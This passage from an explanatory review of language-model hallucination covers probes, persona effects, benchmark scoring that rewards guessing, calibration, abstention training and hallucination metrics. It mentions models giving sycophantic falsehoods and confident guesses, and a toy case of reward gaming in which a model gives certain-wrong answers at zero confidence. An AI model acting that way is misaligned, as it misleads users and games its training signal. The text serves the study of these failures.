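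Reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to make false claims and then build on them. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) cites several studies in which this happened. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a test about things that do not exist, reasoning models hallucinated more than other models overall, although they abstained more often when asked only whether the thing existed. It is unclear whether longer reasoning caused this, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

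Models that reason usually differ from other models in other ways too, including their training data and later training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, looked for comparisons that held these differences constant. None of the 58 relevant sources they reviewed established that a specific change had improved a model's reasoning while making it less reliable about facts.

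### Can internal signals show whether an answer is true?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 could identify many of their own false claims, which suggests that a model can contain information its answer does not reflect. Researchers look for such information with a probe, usually a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. They fit the weights on statements already labelled true or false, then test the probe on new ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarizes work by Orgad and colleagues, who found that the signal is concentrated in the tokens that contain the answer, and that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one.

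Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma chat model that tends to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also responds to ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

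A probe can work on the kind of statement it was fitted to and still fail on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes fitted to simple factual statements classified them almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But when the same statements were negated, probes in layers 4 to 10 labelled the true ones false and the false ones true. Probes in the middle layers classified both kinds well.

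Probes can also fail when the wording or kind of statement changes. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evaluations in which paraphrases and typing errors disrupted probes, and others in which probes transferred poorly to new data sets. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B worked well on each other's statements but missed sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe fitted to all the kinds together did well on all of them. A common signal therefore seems to exist, but a probe fitted to one kind of statement may miss it and instead pick up something that merely accompanies truth in its examples, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in ordinary text.

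### What changes under a persona prompt

A persona can make a model reply that it doesn't know an answer it would otherwise give correctly. Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it did not know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the persona, it correctly gave 3√3. With the persona, features for young children and for role-play had activated the "I don't know" features. Kauvar presents this as a preliminary study of a single prompt.

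Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to test whether role-play changes a model's internal signal of truth. Their 15 personas included Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Prompts reliably made Llama 3.3 70B speak in character, but this signal remained largely the same. Even after further training on 300 in-character answers, probe scores for the false beliefs of the persona's era moved only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. The prompts did have a selective effect, making falsehoods the persona would have believed score closer to true than falsehoods it would have rejected.

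In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) fitted probes to uncontroversial facts without any persona, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The probes mostly remained accurate on ordinary facts, but their results on disputed subjects such as climate change and election fraud depended on the persona. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, one probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and well below 50% with the conservative one.

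Both studies found that a persona prompt leaves ordinary facts largely intact. Opinion surveys more often cover the disputed matters on which Kozlowski and colleagues found large shifts. Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the personas with simpler language models trained on partisan news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the liberal and conservative personas resembled those between the liberal and conservative texts, with an average correlation of 0.64 across eight models. But these texts come from journalists, podcasters and campaign staff, whose associations may differ from those of ordinary voters.

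No published study appears to have examined how a model computes a survey answer for a persona with a given age, sex and education, or whether the known-entity mechanism is involved. The experiments with Batkin and Jordan depended on whether the model had learned about the person named. "A 45-year-old voter" contains only familiar words and names nobody, so those experiments cannot show whether such a prompt would suppress the default refusal in the same way.

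## Why do falsehoods survive the later stages of training?

After pretraining, developers can teach a model to admit ignorance, for example by training it on sample conversations that include "I don't know" or by penalizing invented facts. These methods help, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists because developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing.

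### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p*, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. If the list of plausible answers is finite and one of them is correct, at least one must have a probability above zero, so there is always a guess with a higher expected score than abstaining.

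Suppose a test has 10,000 questions about birthdays that a model never learned. A model that guesses a date each time will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong. Binary grading gives false answers and abstentions the same score of zero, so this model will score about 27 points higher than one that always abstains.

Kalai and colleagues give a real example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using two of OpenAI's smaller models:

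| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On the ordinary test, the older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) than GPT-5-mini, but it makes nearly three times as many errors. In a later run, Kalai and colleagues told both models to answer every question. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63% to under 2%, its errors rose from 21% to 77%, and its accuracy rose from 16% to 22%, ahead of o4-mini's 20%. GPT-5-mini had therefore scored lower on the ordinary test because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

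Developers use such scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, so a change that makes a model abstain instead of guess can appear to make it worse. Post-training also uses binary grades directly. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program grades them, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that received high grades. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the grade is usually just right or wrong, which encourages the model to answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

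### How ten leading benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Nine of the ten use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | The correct option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | The correct option or an exact match | None |
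| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | An answer equivalent to the official one | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The correct option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | None |
| SWE-bench | A software repair that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | A rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that does not help the user, which could describe "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains errors or hallucinations. Several other benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept wrong answers, including long, incorrect solutions to mathematical problems.

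Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if they are all correct.

The review is short and covers only the most visible tests. The organizers of HELM, one of the four leaderboards, also maintain a much larger collection of tests, including questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. Some developers have also stopped relying on accuracy alone. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for every wrong answer.

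### How large should the penalty be?

If an error costs *L* points, a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, the expected score of an answer is

*p − (1 − p)·L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than

*t = L / (1 + L)*

A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold *t*. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. At a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The preprint misprints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, which would give a threshold of 67%.)

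Examiners have penalized wrong answers for decades, for instance in Indian entrance examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They want this done in existing popular benchmarks, because developers pay little attention to separate hallucination tests.

They want the penalty stated because the right one depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often will score best under lenient scoring, and one that abstains more often will score best under strict scoring. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can do best under both.

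An open rubric can also reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. A correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention *t*. If *t* is 0.75, guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3.

### The experiment with four leading models

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring affects how effective a method for reducing hallucination appears. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. The method was a consistency check in which a model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the first answer was kept; otherwise, the response became "I don't know".

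The team ran the test twice, once with the plain questions and the scoring hidden, and once with an open rubric. The table shows the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Hidden scoring, no penalty | Hidden scoring, penalty 1 | Stated scoring, no penalty | Stated scoring, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
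| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With hidden scoring and no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But the check also reduced the share of wrong answers, calculated as accuracy minus the score at penalty 1, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. With stated scoring, all four models scored higher with the check at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

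The penalty accounts for much of this reversal, since at penalty 1 the check also did better when the scoring was hidden. It did better under stated scoring with no penalty too, but abstaining is pointless there, so the team had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. That result shows that two attempts beat one, but it is little evidence about abstention. The check also requires several times as much computation as a single answer, and the comparison did not adjust for this.

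Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't state how answers would be scored. When it was told to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so part of the accuracy gap between it and the other models came from its abstaining more often.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The prompt gave the exact score for abstaining, so hidden scoring rules cannot explain why they scored below zero.

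### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training may cause some of the overconfidence. In the OpenAI measurements that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar change in four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon compared versions from before and after preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The gap between the average probability of the option a model chose and the share of its choices that were correct widened by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

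Most of this change was a uniform sharpening of the probabilities, like the effect of a lower temperature. When Moon rescaled the probabilities with one temperature per model, calibration was about as good after the stage as before it. The models also ranked their likelier answers above their less likely ones about as well as before. The probabilities therefore still contained information about uncertainty, though in exaggerated form. Scores under a stated penalty improved in all four model families over the same stage, so sharpening did not simply lead to worse decisions.

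Moon tested factual questions, but in silicon sampling the same sharpening would turn a modest majority for one answer into a large one.

Fine-tuning a model on information new to it during post-training may at first lower its hallucination rate and later raise it, according to Kalai and colleagues' summary of 2024 work by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues. One possible reason for the rise is that such examples train the model to state answers for which it has stored no fact.

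Human ratings are a third possible cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them, which could reward a falsehood the rater already believes. This evidence does not establish the common explanation that raters prefer confident prose and so teach models to sound sure. Human feedback has also reduced some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

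### Training that rewards honest uncertainty

If binary rewards encourage guessing, developers can change the rewards. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a training algorithm that compares the rewards of a group of responses to the same question. In the paper's example, one response is an abstention and the other a hallucination. If both receive −1, the algorithm doesn't favour the abstention, but it does if the abstention receives 0 instead. When a group also contained a correct answer, the new reward discouraged abstaining, and abstentions in such groups became rarer as training went on.

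An open rubric requires a model to adapt to many thresholds, not just the one built into a fixed reward. Wu and colleagues tried to train the small model Qwen3-4B to do this on mathematics problems, stating a random threshold in each prompt and setting the penalty to match. But how often the model abstained barely depended on the stated threshold, and it abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty.

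They had more success when the model stated a confidence *c* with each answer. Averaging the rewards over all thresholds gives 2*c* − *c*² for a correct answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

*2cq − c²*

which is highest when *c* equals *q*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 100% earns 0.20 and stating 30% earns 0.27. Software can then withhold any answer whose stated confidence falls below the user's threshold.

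On BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics test, withholding doubtful answers improved the trained model's ratio of correct to false answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, the trained model's confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had trained only on mathematics and answered far fewer questions correctly. This supports Kalai and colleagues' point that a model with little knowledge can still recognise its limits. In their example, a small model that has learned no Māori can answer that it doesn't know, while one that has learned a little has to judge whether that is enough.

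The choice of reward formula affects accuracy as well as calibration. With the formula above, an honest model's expected reward is *q*², so choosing an answer more likely to be right always increases it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compared a reward of this type with a logarithmic one on a toy task. Under the logarithmic reward, the model learned to give an answer that was certain to be wrong and to state 0% confidence in it, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. Under the squared reward, the model reached 34% accuracy and stayed well calibrated.

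Results from late 2026 are mixed. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found no consistent gain from reinforcement learning in Qwen3-14B, though they trained it on only 504 questions. A separately trained selector, which judged whether to release each answer, did better than a filter based on the original model's confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 15%. On NQ-Open, a second set, the selector still scored lower than abstaining on every question would have.

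More abstention does not prove that a model is estimating how likely it is to be right. In Moon's tests, abstention depended on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the threshold. Adding a line that told models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by less than 1 point.

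Moon then trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that was not used in training. At 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words." The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the 75% threshold, which was also not used in training, Qwen2.5-7B scored better than it would have by always abstaining.

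Applying the threshold outside the model is more reliable. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models rarely abstained even under high stated penalties, so it applies the optimal rule itself, using the confidence each model had given. Moon's version first corrected the models' confidence using questions with known answers. It released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But a correction fitted on TriviaQA did not carry over to PopQA, another set of factual questions, where at the 75% threshold the method scored worse than always abstaining.

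### Objections to the incentive account

Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy and web search will not eliminate the problem, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. When a search finds nothing useful, binary grading still rewards a guess. They also doubt that a better hallucination test would be enough, because a model that does well on it by abstaining would lose points on hundreds of other tests.

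Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics have a weakness, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model could learn to follow thresholds in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues also accept that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining is crude, since a useful reply may hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. They argue, however, that a test with three categories at least allows "I don't know" as an answer.

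The evidence that benchmarks sustain hallucination is indirect. The SimpleQA experiment shows that a useful check can look harmful when models are scored on accuracy, but it does not show that any developer has rejected a check for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so accuracy on one test does not by itself determine whether a model is released. The losses at penalties of 3 and 9 also suggest a problem that better scoring alone cannot solve. A model given the penalty for an error may still misjudge its chance of making one, or fail to use that estimate when it decides whether to answer.

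## How are hallucination rates measured, and what do the figures mean?

A published hallucination rate depends on the task, the grader and the denominator. Changing only the denominator can give a rate of 37% or 86% for the same set of answers.

### Short questions with one right answer

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time, such as a name or a date. One person wrote each question and answer using a web source, and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the reference answers are faulty, so even a model that answered every question correctly would score a few points below 100%. In 2025 Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified,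 a selection of 1,000 of these questions with fewer duplicates, corrected answers and a better balance of topics.

A newer test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), covers more specialized knowledge. Its developers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on law, health, business, software engineering and other fields. Software based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out questions that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without web search. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but unlike Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, it doesn't state a penalty for wrong answers.

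The original grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sorted responses into four classes. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. A response of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model responds that it isn't certain without checking a source, the response counts as not attempted.

Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini as the grader because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than three other models' grades did, but they give no error rate for its grading. Some errors are likely, because the grading instructions are inconsistent. They require numbers to be right to the last significant figure, yet accept a height of 1.75 metres when the reference is 1.73. They treat "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially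 correct when it is 28 million.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis switched to a newer model for checking answers. It reports that most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than 1 point, and that the largest increase was 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This is reassuring about the rankings, but the index averages many tests, so scores on any one test could have changed more.

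Grading errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right and 2 wrong, and declines 3. If the grader marks 2% of the right answers as wrong, the model appears to have made 3.9 errors, almost twice the real number. For a model that gets 50 right and 50 wrong, the same grading error rate would only raise the count from 50 to 51.

### Three totals for the same errors

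Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 40 |
| Wrong | 37 | 12 |
| Abstained | 6 | 48 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 37% | 12% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 39% | 23% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 86% | 20% |
| Score with an error penalty of 1 | 20 | 28 |

Dividing the number of false answers by the number of all questions gives the chance that someone who asks a question of this kind will get a false answer. Dividing by the number of questions the model attempted gives the chance that an answer it offers is false. Dividing by the number of questions it did not answer correctly shows how often it gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one.

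Model A has the higher accuracy, but Model B wins if each error costs a point. The two tie at a penalty of 0.68.

SimpleQA's developers also report an F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempts that are right:

*F = 2 · correct / (all questions + attempts)*

Model A has an F-score of 59% and Model B 53%, so the model that guesses more still ranks higher. An extra guess with probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it tends to raise the score whenever *p* is above half the current F-score. For Model A, a guess with a 30% chance of being right would raise the score on average.

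Artificial Analysis uses the questions not answered correctly as the total. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

*wrong / (partially correct + wrong + abstained)*

This definition explains a result that caused some alarm in April 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%. *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* (Live in the Future) gives the model's hallucination rate as 86%. That is 86% of the 43% of questions it failed to answer correctly, so it gave a wrong answer to about 37 questions in every 100. Model A has the same figures.

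Live in the Future also divides 86 by 57 and concludes that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That calculation is wrong because the 57% is a share of all questions, while the 86% is a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly. The model gave 37 wrong answers for every 57 correct ones, a ratio of about 0.65.

Under this definition, the rate can rise when a model gets better. If Model A learned the answers to the six questions it used to decline, it would have 63 right, 37 wrong and no abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 86% to 100% without any new errors. The rate also covers a different set of questions for each model, because a strong model misses mostly the hardest questions while a weak one also misses many easy ones.

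Anthropic's Claude Fable models show a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%. Correct and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the two models scored the same when one point was deducted for each wrong answer.

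A low rate can also be misleading, because a program that always abstains has a rate of zero. In an earlier ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. Jackson and colleagues therefore use a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as their main measure. Even on this score, a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth when the test came out in November 2025, because only three of 36 models scored above zero.

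### Scores in autumn 2026

In October 2026 the company revised the test by removing questions that no longer separated the leading models, and most models' scores fell as a result. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* nevertheless lists Claude Fable 5.2 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, far above earlier models' results on the easier version. The difference between the two figures means that the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly.

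The table compares this result with earlier ones. Where a source gives only some of the figures, the others are approximate values calculated from the definitions.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
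| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it gives less than half as many false answers. Most of the progress since 2025 has come from models answering more questions correctly. Their behaviour when they can't answer correctly has improved much less consistently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports the same pattern for Opus 5, which gained 7 points on the test while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

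Artificial Analysis reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the revised test, both 4%. They therefore answer at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and a score no higher than 64 must have an accuracy of about 66% or lower. So the two Gemini models give fewer false answers than Fable 5.2 but leave more questions unanswered. Someone who can look up the missing facts elsewhere might well prefer that.

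OpenAI has also reduced its models' guessing. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by 4 points, so the improvement did not come from declining questions the older model could answer.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has used separate tests for factual hallucinations, multilingual factual hallucinations, false-premise questions, and hallucinations about material in the prompt. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers an internal test of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. The model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Those wrong answers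 are 31% of the questions it attempted and 68% of those it did not answer correctly, so readers need to know which total another developer used before comparing figures.

### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation can contain both true and false statements, so a single grade for the whole answer loses most of the information. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a long answer into short claims, checks each one against Wikipedia, and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, a physicist from Warsaw, won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911" contains four claims: her profession, her city and the two prizes.

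Human checkers found support for only 58% of the claims in biographies that ChatGPT wrote. Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker, whose overall scores differed from the human ones by less than 2 percentage points. The checker could still have misjudged more than 2% of the claims, because if it wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others, the overall score stays the same.

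In 2024, a Google DeepMind team measured errors on individual claims with a method called SAFE. A language model splits an answer into claims, searches Google for each one and judges whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The team examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE misjudged about 7% of all claims and the annotators at least 21%. Human judgement is therefore an imperfect standard for testing automatic graders, especially when annotators work quickly on unfamiliar subjects.

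An unsupported claim is not always false. Wikipedia leaves out many true details about minor figures, and a search may miss the relevant page. The score also gives short answers an advantage, because a model can raise its percentage by leaving out anything difficult. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores higher than one with 40 out of 50, though the longer answer has over four times as much correct information. The DeepMind team therefore combined the share of supported claims with a measure of whether the answer contained enough of them.

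A low error rate per claim can still leave errors in most answers. If an answer makes 50 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all 50 are true is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so 64% of such answers would contain at least one false claim. In practice, the share of answers with an error would probably be lower, because false claims tend to occur together, as Chakrabarti found in the Qwen3 models. The same number of errors then falls in fewer answers.

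### Summaries checked against a document

Summarization tests measure how faithful a model's summaries are to their source documents. On a well-known leaderboard run by the software company Vectara, each model summarizes a set of documents, and Vectara's own classifier, a model trained to spot unsupported statements, judges the results. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked second in October 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.7%, behind a specialized model with 0.6%.

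These rates are far below those for AA-Omniscience, mainly because the task is easier. The prompt contains all the facts the model needs, so it does not have to recall anything. The denominator also differs, because the rate is a share of all summaries, not just those that went wrong in some way.

At such low rates, the classifier's own mistakes could account for the whole result. If it wrongly flagged 1% of faithful summaries, a model that never made an error would have a measured rate of 1%, above Gemini's 0.7%. A difference of 0.1 percentage points between two models also means little unless the classifier is extremely reliable. The classifier could also favour models whose wording resembles the examples it was trained on.

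Newer tests apply the same principle to longer professional work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark, developed with the legal software company Harvey, in which AI agents read case files and write documents such as memos. It has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and three judges assess each document. Since a recent revision, the judges also check each document against the case files. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion, which is closer to how a court would treat it.

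### Detecting errors without an answer key

All these tests need a reference answer, a search engine or a source document, and a user who asks a chatbot a new question often has none of these. The user can instead ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, as in the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed a more precise version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which *Nature* published in 2024. Their method has three steps. The model first answers the same question several times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, placing two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, a formula measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

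*H = −Σ P(C) · ln P(C)*

Here *P*(*C*) is the share of answers in group *C*, and the sum runs over all groups. This simplified version uses only counts of answers, while the full version also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to them.

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times where an architect studied. Five answers mean Vienna, three mean Graz and two mean Linz. The semantic entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or 1.03. If all ten answers mean Vienna, it is 0. If they name ten different cities, it is ln 10, or 2.30, the highest value possible with ten answers.

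Answers are grouped by meaning because a model can express the same answer in many ways. "Vienna", "She studied in Vienna" and "The Austrian capital" are different strings of tokens. If each wording counted separately, ten wordings of the same answer would have an entropy of 2.30, which would suggest that the model was uncertain even though its answer never changed.

Semantic entropy works well on birthdays. DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday were all different, so their semantic entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that, across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. For ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, the figure was 69%.

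Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model makes consistently. If the architect studied in Vienna and the model answers Graz ten times, the entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. DeepSeek-V3's ten wrong counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" came close to this case, since all were 2 or 3 and their entropy was therefore at most ln 2, or 0.69. Popular misconceptions in the training text can also cause consistent errors. Post-training may make the problem worse, since the sharpening of probabilities that Moon measured would make a model repeat its most probable answer more often.

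Farquhar and colleagues say they aimed to detect only arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random draw of tokens. Their method also assumes that a question has one right answer. When real people disagree about a survey question, a researcher may want widely spread answers.

### Do errors survive rephrasing?

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) examined 91 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all of which concerned text and had "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from measuring uncertainty. A method could therefore do well in many of these studies by flagging responses already worded as uncertain.

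The team also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Nineteen said the most important aspect of hallucination was whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. The sample is small and the respondents volunteered, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

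Kim and colleagues propose a simple test for telling missing facts from misapplied ones. When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again in different words, without adding any hints, and also vary the instructions and the temperature. The result falls into one of three classes:

- If at least one attempt gives the correct answer, the model could reach the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. Kim and colleagues call this a semantic illusion. The name comes from a psychology experiment that asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.
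- If every attempt is wrong and the model never expresses doubt, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. They call this a confabulation.
- If every attempt fails but the model expresses doubt at least once, they classify the response as expressed uncertainty and do not count it as a hallucination.

Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for errors that change from one attempt to the next. "Recoverable error" and "persistent error" are less ambiguous names for Kim and colleagues' two kinds of hallucination.

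The team ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table shows the distribution of the questions the models first got wrong, based on ten rewordings.

| Instructions | Persistent error | Recoverable error | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ask for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One version also allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

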